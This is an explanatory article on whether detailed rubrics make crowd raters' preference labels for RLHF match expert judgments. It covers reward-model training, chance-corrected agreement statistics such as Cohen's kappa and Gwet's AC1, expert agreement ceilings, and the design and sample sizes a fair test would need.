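# Do detailed annotation criteria bring crowd raters closer to experts in preference data?

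## Preference data, crowd raters and the kinds of criteria they are given

Preference data record people's judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Each record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, both answers and a label for the better one. Developers use these data to tune language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after the models have learned to predict text. Many labels have come from crowd raters, paid annotators whom companies recruit without asking for expertise in the subject. A crowd rater can usually tell which of two answers reads better, but it is less clear whether they can tell which one gives the right drug dose. An expert, meaning someone with professional or graduate training in the subject, may well choose the other answer.

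One proposed remedy is to give crowd raters detailed criteria instead of only asking them to choose the better answer, in the hope that raters who know what to look for will label more like experts. A criterion is one stated standard for judging an answer, and a rubric is a written set of criteria with a way of scoring each.

### One pair through the pipeline

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central idea of RLHF is to ask people for comparisons, because a labeler can then just pick the better of two responses without inventing an absolute score.

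In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI tuned models to summarize Reddit posts. One pair of summaries covers a post by a pet owner whose dogs have fleas. The only treatment that has worked is a drug called Comfortis, but the owner has read that some dogs react badly to it and wants to hear from others. According to summary A, the fleas are growing resistant to most products, including Comfortis, and the owner wants a lasting treatment that won't harm the dogs. According to summary B, nothing has worked, Comfortis is no long-term solution, and the owner would like information about it. Both are partly wrong, since Comfortis did work, but B at least keeps the owner's question about the drug, so a rater might pick B.

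The labelled pair then goes to a reward model, a second model that learns from many such pairs to score answers. For a post $x$ and a summary $y$ it outputs a number $r(x,y)$. The difference between two scores stands for the log odds that a person prefers one summary to the other, so the predicted chance that B wins is

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

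Training lowers the negative logarithm of that chance. In a made-up example, the model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.4, which gives B a 35% chance of winning and a loss of 1.04. Training raises B's score and lowers A's. When A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.9, B's chance rises to 60% and the loss falls to 0.51.

In the last step, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the language model from producing text unlike anything the reward model had seen. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the preference data (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*), but they still depend on the same labels.

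The label records which response the rater chose, but not why. A rater who chose B may have liked the question at the end, preferred the wording, or spotted the mistake in A and missed the one in B. If raters repeatedly miss the same kind of error, the reward model will learn to miss it too.

### Four meanings of "fine-grained"

Researchers call feedback "fine-grained" when they have changed quite different things about the task. The flea pair shows how different.

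A rater can get longer instructions and still make one choice. Stiennon and colleagues told their labelers to consider essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in that order of importance, and warned them that there is no firm rule for trading these off. A rater who follows that order will first ask which summary better represents the post, and will probably choose B. The rater records only an overall preference, with no separate answer for each criterion, so the label has the same form as one from a rater who got no instructions.

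Asking raters about each quality separately produces several answers per summary instead of a single choice between summaries. For another task, the same team had labelers score each summary from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with written descriptions of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 look like. Under the accuracy rubric, a summary that makes any claim the post does not support, however small, can score at most 5. Both flea summaries make such a claim, so they may get the same accuracy score. Someone still has to combine the eight scores to pick a winner. The questions can also be yes-or-no checklist items, much like the rules that raters checked for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. For example, the answer to "Does the summary mention the possible harm to the dogs?" is yes for A and no for B. That item favors the summary that the first rater rejected, so the result depends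 heavily on which items are on the list.

Another change is to have raters judge smaller pieces of text. A rater going sentence by sentence would mark A's first sentence false, its second fine and its third vague. The rater might ask the same question about every sentence ("does the post support this?"), so smaller units need not mean more criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, separates the two. One of its axes runs from a single overall verdict, through separately scored dimensions, to minimal yes-or-no propositions. The other distinguishes judgments of the final output from judgments of the steps that led to it.

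Last, the scale can have more points, so that the rater marks B as slightly better or much better. Of the four options, this one does the least to make up for what a rater doesn't know. A rater who has misread the sentence about Comfortis will misread it on a nine-point scale too. The reward model may also never be trained on the extra detail. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the strength of each preference, but dropped the weakest ones and treated the rest as equal.

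Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for another. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% for one overall preference. Those figures concern separate questions, and they measure how often raters from the same group give the same label (inter-rater agreement). In *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset that 70 full-time crowdworkers labelled, researchers traced their disagreements with the annotators to over-simple criteria for harm. After they changed the criteria, agreement between the two groups rose by about 15%. This is closer to an example of better instructions for the same label. Neither result covers sentence-level judgments or longer scales, and neither compares the raters with subject experts.

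### How the first projects chose and instructed raters

The best-known agreement figures date from 2020 to 2022, when models were far weaker, but people still quote them, often without asking who agreed with whom.

In earlier work from 2019, labelers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore hired their own labelers, paid them by the hour, trained them on detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers. Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, for which OpenAI screened candidates and kept about 40 contractors. Candidates faced a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers, both on flagging sensitive text and on ranking answers. Labelers scored each answer from 1 to 7,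 worked through yes-or-no items and then ranked between four and nine answers, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings.

The InstructGPT instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" at some length, and they changed during the project. Labelers were to prioritize helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A careful rater could therefore have followed the instructions at both stages and given the same pair opposite labels.

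Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose which workers to keep based on the quality and variety of their writing, guessing that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter workers on agreement.

| Project | Who rated | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained labelers | Researchers | 77% ± 2 |
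| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | One another | 73% ± 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labelers | One another | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labelers who produced no training data | One another | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Researchers | About 63% |

With two options, chance agreement is 50%. Training and instructions may explain part of the difference between 77% and 63%, but the tasks also differed. The 77% comes from comparisons of short summaries of a post that labelers could reread, and the 63% from comparisons of replies in open-ended conversations. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the roughly 320 examples behind their 63% were a poor sample. Difficulty alone can change agreement a lot. In the summary project, agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest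 comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

The InstructGPT rows do not belong in that comparison because they show agreement among labelers. The 75% was a requirement for becoming a labeler, so quoting it as a result would be a mistake.

The second row shows that researchers agreed with one another no more often than labelers agreed with them. If experts disagree among themselves, no crowd rater can match all of them, and this sets an expert ceiling on agreement. Discussion can raise that ceiling. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement reached about 95%. Combining labels also helped, since the majority label of three labelers matched researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label.

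All of these researchers were judging a task they had designed themselves, so agreement with them shows how well the raters picked up what the designers wanted. This is different from expert agreement, which is how often a crowd rater's label matches an expert's on the same item.

### Who supplies the labels now

Researchers still use crowd workers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used 468 workers from the recruiting platform Prolific to annotate 900 answers by AI assistants, with about five assessments per answer. In the same study, OpenAI's model o3 matched the mean human score better than individual workers matched the mean of the other workers (0.583 against 0.320, where 1 is perfect agreement). This does not show that a model labels preference pairs as an expert would, because o3 was compared with the crowd's average and the task was to evaluate assistants.

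Much of the money now goes to hired professionals. Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day to produce training data, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. Mercor's lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates judge models' answers, while a competitor, Surge AI, concentrates on RLHF and expert preference data. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour by October. These sums cover many kinds of work, so the number of preference labels can't be worked out from them.

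The professionals write criteria for judging answers as well as choosing between them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a former content marketer who joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then exhaustive lists of what made those answers ideal, spending several hours on each task. This work puts the expert's knowledge into the criteria, which lower-paid raters could then apply, provided the criteria preserve that knowledge.

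In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model makes the comparison instead of a human. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites results showing that AI labels match human labels on summarization and dialogue at much lower cost. It also warns that a biased or overconfident AI judge distorts the models that developers train on its labels.

### Whether experts are the right people to match

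Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater might have. Under extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, and the right label is the one the designers would have given. Under evidence, raters report on something independent of the designers, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, a representative group of raters gets a say because of whom it represents, as a legislature does, and there may be no correct answer.

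The right target for a crowd rater depends on the job. When the job is to give evidence about a fact, such as Coyne's example of whether a model has the dose of a medication right, designers have no special standing, people with expertise should take priority, and agreement with experts is a fair test of a crowd rater. The same applies to skilled work, such as judging whether a legal argument holds up. Whether it is offensive to repeat the rude words in a popular song is a question about community standards. An expert might be a good judge of those, but the default is to ask a representative sample. Tone is largely for the designers to decide. Coyne recommends authority for deciding whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, because refusing to answer raises an issue of democratic legitimacy, even though the question has a factual answer.

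Under this scheme, both OpenAI projects count as extension, so the researchers are by definition the right standard of comparison. Coyne classes Bai and colleagues' work as evidence, but skill in writing does little to qualify someone to give evidence about facts. Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking from their crowdworkers, who often preferred answers containing dead web links.

On questions of value, more agreement among raters can be a bad sign. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without holding a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Raters without settled opinions will probably follow a detailed rubric readily, and their labels will converge on the views of whoever wrote it. That convergence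 is the goal under extension, where raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, but it defeats the purpose under authority, where the raters' own judgment is meant to count. Coyne lists calibrating raters through worked examples among the practices that suppress the independence that authority requires.

Most preference pairs mix these questions. A veterinarian knows better than a crowd rater whether Comfortis is safe for dogs. Any careful reader can check whether summary A contradicts the post, and the veterinarian's taste counts for no more than anyone else's on how much detail a short summary should give up for clarity. Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. A single overall preference cannot show whether a crowd rater disagreed with the veterinarian only about style or got the medicine wrong.

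## How agreement with experts is measured and tested

Suppose a crowd rater and a veterinarian each label the same 100 preference pairs about pets. The simplest measure of expert agreement is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which their labels match. If they match on 76 pairs, raw agreement is 76%. But a rater who tossed a coin for each pair would match the veterinarian on about 50, so some of the 76 matches are probably due to chance. Most other measures subtract a correction for chance, and the size of that correction can change whether a rubric appears to improve agreement.

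### Agreement beyond chance

The measures in the kappa family share one form, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among them, gives as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. In Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters, chance depends on how often each of them used each label. If one rater chooses A for a share $a$ of the pairs and the other for a share $b$, then

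$$P_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Randolph's kappa leaves the raters' habits out and treats all $k$ possible labels as equally likely. Chance agreement is then $1/k$, and the formula becomes

$$\kappa_R = \frac{kP_o - 1}{k - 1}$$

This formula has other names. For two raters, James lists it as Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give about India, calls it "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", or PABAK.

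The choice between the two definitions of chance agreement hardly matters for an ordinary preference label. If the crowd rater and the veterinarian each choose A half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 under either definition. With 76 matches out of 100, chance-corrected agreement is then (0.76 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.52.

Suppose two raters check 100 answers against a checklist item such as "Is the answer free of dangerous advice?" Each says yes 90 times, and they match on 84 answers. Chance agreement for Cohen's kappa is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so Cohen's kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. Randolph's kappa is 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68. By a common convention, 0.11 counts as "slight" agreement and 0.68 as "substantial", although James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

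The last column below shows what two raters would score on average if each said yes to 90% of the answers at random.

| Measure | Overall preference | Checklist item | Random answers, 90% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76% | 84% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no item, the estimate is $P_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of answers marked yes, averaged over both raters. This gives 0.50 when the labels are balanced and only 0.18 here. The estimate falls as the labels become more lopsided, whereas in Cohen's kappa it rises.

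Researchers often turn to AC1 or Randolph's formula when Cohen's kappa seems unfairly low. *RupeeBias* reported PABAK because its validators had judged nearly every translation acceptable, and Cohen's kappa can fall towards zero when one label dominates. That justifies doubting a low Cohen's kappa but doesn't show that a high PABAK is reliable. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn that AC1 and Randolph's formula can both be positive even when raters label independently, if they favour one label at the same rate. In the table, random ratings score 0.64 and 0.78 on these measures, and the two people who read the answers score only slightly higher.

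The counts behind the coefficients are more informative. Both raters said yes to 82 answers, both said no to 2, and they split on 16. Each flagged ten answers as dangerous, but only two were the same answers, and one would be expected by chance. The crowd rater therefore missed eight of the veterinarian's ten cases, which is a serious failure if the item is meant to catch dangerous advice, and it isn't apparent from the 84% agreement. On other tasks, agreement on the common label matters too. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers completing an inspection checklist, where nearly every box for a defect should stay empty and confirming this is part of the job. They advise researchers to choose the main coefficient before seeing the results, and to report raw agreement and the frequency of each label next to it.

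Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters, using everyone's pooled labels to estimate chance. When nearly all the labels fall in one category, as often happens in real data, kappa can be low even though raters mostly agree. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five AI judges sorted eight collections of prompts into categories. In four of the collections, more than 99% of the consensus labels were the same category, and Fleiss' kappa was close to zero even though raw agreement was between 0.85 and 0.99.

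Human raters can also agree often and still have a kappa near or below zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a project on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave the form of a summary the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet their kappa was −0.11. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models but had a Cohen's kappa of 0.00. This can happen because if one rater gives every item the same score, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is zero however often the two raters match.

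The choice of agreement statistic can mislead most when comparing two types of question. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) hired 46 contractors, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, to judge search results. The contractors agreed with one another on the better of two search systems 72.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.421. On a yes-or-no item that they answered yes only 11.8% of the time, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, which together imply raw agreement of about 88%. A researcher could therefore cite raw agreement to claim that the yes-or-no item was about 16 percentage points more reliable than the choice between systems, or cite kappa to claim that it was no more reliable. A fair test of a rubric has to compare the same kind of label, namely which answer is better, under both conditions.

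A low kappa can also reflect real disagreement, as it did in *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026). Three physicians judged which of two simulated patients seemed more realistic, or called them comparable, and Fleiss' kappa was near zero. Won, Kook and Jo attribute this partly to skewed labels, but AC1, which is less sensitive to skew, was only 0.06. At least two of the three physicians agreed in 70% of cases, which is below the 78% expected if each had picked at random among the three options. Agreement was higher, with an AC1 of 0.48, on cases where the physicians gave a definite judgment in an area they felt confident about.

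### Longer scales, ties and missing labels

Preference labels often have more than two values, and how researchers handle the extra values can change measured agreement with experts more than a rubric would.

Suppose a crowd rater and a veterinarian each mark 100 pairs as A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better or B much better. They give the same mark on 48 pairs. On another 28 they choose the same answer but differ on how much better it is. On the last 24, one marks A slightly better and the other marks B slightly better. Raw agreement is 48%, and if each rater used each "much better" mark 19 times and each "slightly better" mark 31 times, Cohen's kappa is 0.29. Merging the scale into a plain choice between A and B turns the 28 pairs that differed only in degree into matches, so the same ratings now give a raw agreement of 76% and a kappa of 0.52.

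Quadratic weighted kappa keeps all four marks but gives partial credit for near-misses. For marks $i$ and $j$ on a scale with $k$ points, the credit is

$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

On the four-point scale, ratings one step apart get 8/9 of full credit, ratings two steps apart get 5/9, and ratings three steps apart get none. With these weights, the same 100 pairs give a kappa of 0.74. The weighting is reasonable when the points are grades of one quality. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, raters scored how easily users could get and run each model. They differed only by one level, always at the same boundary, and their weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than the unweighted figure. The weighting is less reasonable for preferences, because a disagreement between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" gets as much credit as one between "A much better" and "A slightly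 better", even though it reverses the label the reward model learns from.

Ties raise a similar problem because experts and crowd raters use them differently. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, checked 30 items and found that experts chose the neutral option more often, while crowd workers tended to avoid it, which made disagreement look worse. For example, the veterinarian might call 20 of 100 pairs a tie, while the crowd rater always picks a side and matches the veterinarian on 60 of the other 80. Agreement is 60% if a tie counts as a mismatch, 70% if it earns half credit, and 75% if the researcher drops the tied pairs. Randolph's kappa also changes, from 0.50 with two labels and the ties dropped to 0.40 with three labels and the ties kept. A rubric that only made crowd raters more willing to call a tie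 could therefore raise or lower measured agreement, depending on a scoring rule that readers may never see.

Crowd data also have gaps, since few raters label every item. Krippendorff's alpha copes with gaps, with any number of raters, and with graded scales. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, and the researcher chooses how much each size of disagreement counts. For two raters who label everything with unordered categories, alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, though James treats them as equivalent. The derivation by Menzner and Leidner shows that alpha pools the two raters' labels to estimate chance, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate, so the figures diverge when a crowd rater says yes much more often than the expert. In the worked example both raters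 use the labels equally often, and alpha is within 0.01 of Cohen's kappa.

Lopsided labels also lower alpha. Two annotators in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) scored the coherence of justifications, and 92% of their averaged scores lay within one point of each other on a ten-point range. But alpha was −0.043, because they gave nearly everything a similar score, which left hardly any variation on which to agree.

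### The limit that experts' own errors set

All of these coefficients treat both raters the same. When one rater is an expert whose label serves as the standard, the expert's mistakes matter too.

Take a set of pairs that each have a right answer. The crowd rater finds it with probability $p$ and the expert with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or, since there are only two options, when both are wrong:

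$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

A crowd rater who is right 70% of the time agrees with an expert who is right 90% of the time on 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 of the pairs. Raising the rater's accuracy to 80% lifts agreement to 0.74. Even a rater who is always right reaches only 0.90, because the expert's errors count as disagreements. If $p$ is the rater's accuracy and $q$ is the expert's, agreement is $(1-q) + p(2q-1)$, so each point of rater accuracy adds $2q-1$ points of agreement. A ten-point gain in accuracy therefore raises agreement by eight points when $q = 0.9$ and by six when $q = 0.8$.

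Experts can disagree a great deal. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. The experts needed at least a master's degree and the ability to read such reports critically, which is a looser standard than training in each report's subject. The team also made the comparisons hard on purpose by keeping only the two best reports for each question. Kappa was highest for law and regulation, at 0.503, and lowest for the arts, at 0.348. When a question is a matter of taste and has no right answer, disagreement reflects a range of opinions, so an accuracy $q$ cannot describe it.

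Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% as a practical upper bound for a model trained on these labels. The formula suggests the real bound is higher. Two experts with the same accuracy $q$ agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 71.4% agreement implies about 83% accuracy. A perfect rater would then match a single expert on 83% of pairs. The project's final labels were majority votes, and a perfect rater would match the majority of three such experts about 92% of the time. Agreement between experts is a useful benchmark, but a good rater can exceed it, as the labelers in OpenAI's summary project did, though the difference was within the margin of error.

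An AI judge also agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with each other in a company's evaluation of its own literature search product. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) had three biomedical experts with doctorates mark which required claims each answer stated. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.48 between two experts and 0.59 between the AI judge and an expert. Dorm and Vesterbacka describe the result as alignment with a noisy panel and don't conclude that the judge is better than the experts.

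The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the derivation. Crowd raters and experts may both be misled by a confident tone and make the same errors. If the crowd rater errs on 30 pairs in 100 and the expert on 10, independence predicts 66% agreement. But if all ten of the expert's errors are on pairs the crowd rater also gets wrong, they agree on 80 pairs, and if none are, they agree on 60. Agreement could therefore rise from 60% to 80% while the crowd rater's accuracy stayed at 70%. A rubric that led crowd raters to repeat the expert's errors would have this effect.

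Some researchers estimate the upper limit of non-expert accuracy by having a second expert label the same data. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), a biomedical expert supplied the reference labels, and the estimated limit was a computer science expert's accuracy against those labels. This method is cheap, but the estimate here depends on one person from outside biomedicine.

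Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the substitute annotator with each expert in turn instead of with a fixed ceiling. They designed the test to decide when a language model can replace human annotators, but the same calculation would work for a crowd rater with a rubric. At least three experts label between 50 and 100 items. The researcher sets one expert aside and checks, for each item, whether the crowd rater or that expert better matches the remaining experts. This gives the share of items on which the crowd rater does at least as well as the expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the crowd rater. A statistical test compares the two shares after subtracting a margin from the expert's, because experts cost more. The researcher repeats this for every expert, and the crowd rater passes by winning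 against at least half of them.

The test gets easier to pass the more the experts disagree. For this reason, Dorm and Vesterbacka declined to call the AI judge they tested adequate, even though it won against all three experts. Before collecting any labels, they had also set minimum values for the experts' own alpha, which were 0.80 for whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 when "contradicted" was a separate label. They kept these minimums even though the experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49.

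### Four groups and a separate reference

To test whether detailed criteria bring crowd raters closer to experts, a researcher needs crowd raters with and without the criteria, and experts with and without them, all judging the same pairs. A separate panel of experts supplies the reference labels without using the criteria. The made-up figures below show how often each group matches that panel.

| Raters | Bare choice | Detailed criteria |
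|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 70% | 75% |
| Experts | 80% | 81% |

Here the criteria help crowd raters more than experts, and the gap shrinks from ten points to six. If experts with criteria had reached 85%, the gap would still be ten points. The criteria would still be useful, but they would be improving everyone's judgment without making up for the knowledge crowd raters lack. If experts had dropped to 76%, the gap would have nearly closed, but partly because experts did worse, perhaps because the rubric left out something they notice when they are free to choose. Researchers need to test experts as well as crowd raters to distinguish these cases.

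Adding detailed criteria tends to change other things too, most obviously the time raters spend on each pair. A rater with ten questions to answer reads more slowly, and slower reading alone might catch a wrong drug dose. The comparison group should therefore spend about as long on each pair, for instance by writing a few sentences about both answers before choosing. Raters who get a rubric usually also get worked examples and corrections, so raters who choose without criteria need as much practice and feedback. Otherwise the study can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the training.

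If the same raters work both with and without a rubric, the order matters. A rater who has spent an hour checking doses with a rubric will keep checking them without it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal professionals alternated between short blocks of rubric scoring and direct comparison, which spreads out fatigue but also lets habits from one task carry over to the other. Randomly assigning each rater to one condition avoids this but requires more raters.

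The most serious confound arises when the same experts write the rubric and supply the reference labels. Suppose that a veterinarian dislikes long answers and adds an item about brevity to the rubric. Crowd raters who follow it will match that veterinarian more often, even if other veterinarians think brevity is irrelevant. If the raters' job is to judge whether the medicine is right, this added agreement is circular, because the rubric told them what the veterinarian prefers. Having the panel label the pairs before anyone drafts the rubric avoids this problem, as does having different experts label the pairs and write the rubric.

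Even an independent panel can bias the result if its members glance at two answers and pick one. They may share the habits of crowd raters who do the same, which would make picking without detailed criteria look better than it is. It would be safer for panel members to check facts, write down their reasons and discuss disagreements before settling on a label.

No published study appears to cover all four cells of the design with preference pairs and an independent reference, though some cover half of it. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares how well experts, students, crowd workers and a language model identify the opinions in a text and what each opinion is about. It does not systematically test how clear the guidelines were, although the researchers noticed that annotators kept misreading parts of them. Only one annotator labeled the expert dataset, so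 it can't be used to estimate how much experts would agree with each other.

*DEXA* (2020) compared non-experts who labelled sentences while seeing expert-labelled examples with non-experts who had worked without them. Kappa against the experts' labels was higher with the examples in almost all cases. Such evidence about agreement with experts is scarce, but the study tested examples rather than criteria, took its comparison labels from an earlier project, and had no experts work under either condition. Language testing researchers have tested two kinds of scoring scale with each of two groups of raters, but the raters scored student essays, and the less specialized group consisted of teachers.

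### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose that criteria raise crowd raters' agreement with the panel from 70% to 75%. A standard calculation gives the number of pairs each group must label for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

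In this formula, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two agreement rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. Each group needs about 1,250 independent pairs. With 30 items, the size of the expert sample in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

Ten raters labelling the same 125 pairs produce 1,250 labels, but these labels are not independent. A confusing pair will mislead several raters at once, and labels from the same rater are also correlated because a careless rater is careless throughout. If each rater labels $m$ pairs and the correlation between results from the same rater is $\rho$, the required number of labels grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 50 pairs per rater and a correlation of only 0.05, that factor is 3.45, so a requirement of 1,250 independent labels rises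 to about 4,300.

Giving both groups the same pairs reduces the number of pairs needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If criteria turn 15% of the pairs from mismatches into matches and 10% from matches into mismatches, the net gain is five points, and about 780 shared pairs are enough to detect it.

An unreliable expert panel further increases the number of pairs needed. If the panel's labels are right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a rise in agreement from 70% to 75% means that the crowd raters' accuracy rose from 75% to about 81%. Against a panel that is right only 80% of the time, the same improvement would appear as a rise in agreement from 65% to just under 69%, and each group would need roughly 2,470 pairs. Paying several careful experts for each reference label may therefore reduce spending on crowd labels.

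Showing that criteria help crowd raters more than they help experts is even harder, because the comparison has four cells (crowd raters and experts, each with and without the criteria) and each adds error. If experts match the panel 80% of the time under both conditions and crowd raters improve by five points, each cell needs about 2,250 independent pairs. The two expert cells therefore need about 4,500 expert labels in addition to the reference panel's own, which may be why nobody seems to have run the experiment.

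### What researchers use instead of expert labels

Most studies of criteria have used easier measures than direct comparison with experts. The easiest is inter-rater agreement, which needs no experts or right answers. It can rule out a close match with experts but can't confirm one. When two raters disagree about which of two answers is better, only one of them can match the expert. So if a group's members disagree on a share $D$ of pairs, their average agreement with any expert cannot exceed $1 - D/2$. For the *Safe RLHF* crowdworkers, that cap is about 81% for overall preferences and about 84% for separate judgments of helpfulness.

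Agreement among raters limits how closely they can all match experts, but increasing it does not necessarily bring them closer. If every rater picks the longer answer, they agree perfectly with each other but match the expert only when the expert also prefers the longer answer. A rubric can unintentionally lead raters to follow such a rule. High inter-rater agreement is therefore only weak evidence that raters match the experts, although low agreement is good evidence that they can't all be doing so.

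Some outside criteria of quality don't depend on anyone's taste, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a cited paper exists. Dorm and Vesterbacka used 668 search queries, each tied to one known paper, and checked whether that paper appeared among the top ten results, which required no judge. But most research questions have many relevant papers, and for those they had to go back to a panel of experts. Outside criteria can also miss problems. A rubric about drug doses could do very well against a table of correct doses and still make raters worse at spotting an answer that no pet owner would understand.

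Even a factual standard can need correction by experts. For another part of the evaluation, Dorm and Vesterbacka had a language model write questions and answer keys, with each required claim tied to a quotation from a paper. Experts reviewed 180 of these questions and left 125 unchanged, reworded 40, edited the answer keys of 14 and discarded one.

A third option is to construct answers that differ in quality. For example, a researcher can change the dose of Comfortis in a sound answer and keep everything else the same. The original is then better by design, so no expert has to read the pair. *JudgmentBench* uses constructed quality levels of this kind. The technique can test the criteria as well as the raters. For each answer key, Dorm and Vesterbacka generated one answer from a model that had read the source paper, one from a model that had read a different valid source, and one from a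 model that had looked nothing up. They flagged the key for the experts if the answer based on the paper covered less than 75% of it. They also flagged it if the answer written from memory covered half or more, because such a key does not reward finding the evidence.

Planted flaws can favor the rubric being tested, because someone chooses them. If the person who plants wrong doses also writes a rubric item about doses, the rubric will look excellent but may not help with the errors that models make unprompted. Planted flaws can also be too easy to spot. Lv and colleagues avoided pairing a strong report with an obviously weak one because such pairs are of little use for learning fine distinctions, and crowd raters who can find a crude error may still miss a subtle one. It is also hard to plant a flaw without changing anything else. If the damaged answer also reads worse, a crowd rater can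 pick the right answer without noticing the dose.

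## Why crowd raters and experts disagree, and what better instructions can fix

Suppose a crowd rater and a veterinarian disagree on which of two answers about flea treatment is better. The rater may not know the safe dose, may have skimmed past it, or may have taken "better" to mean "friendlier". The preference data would contain the same disagreement in each case, but clearer criteria would prevent only some of these cases.

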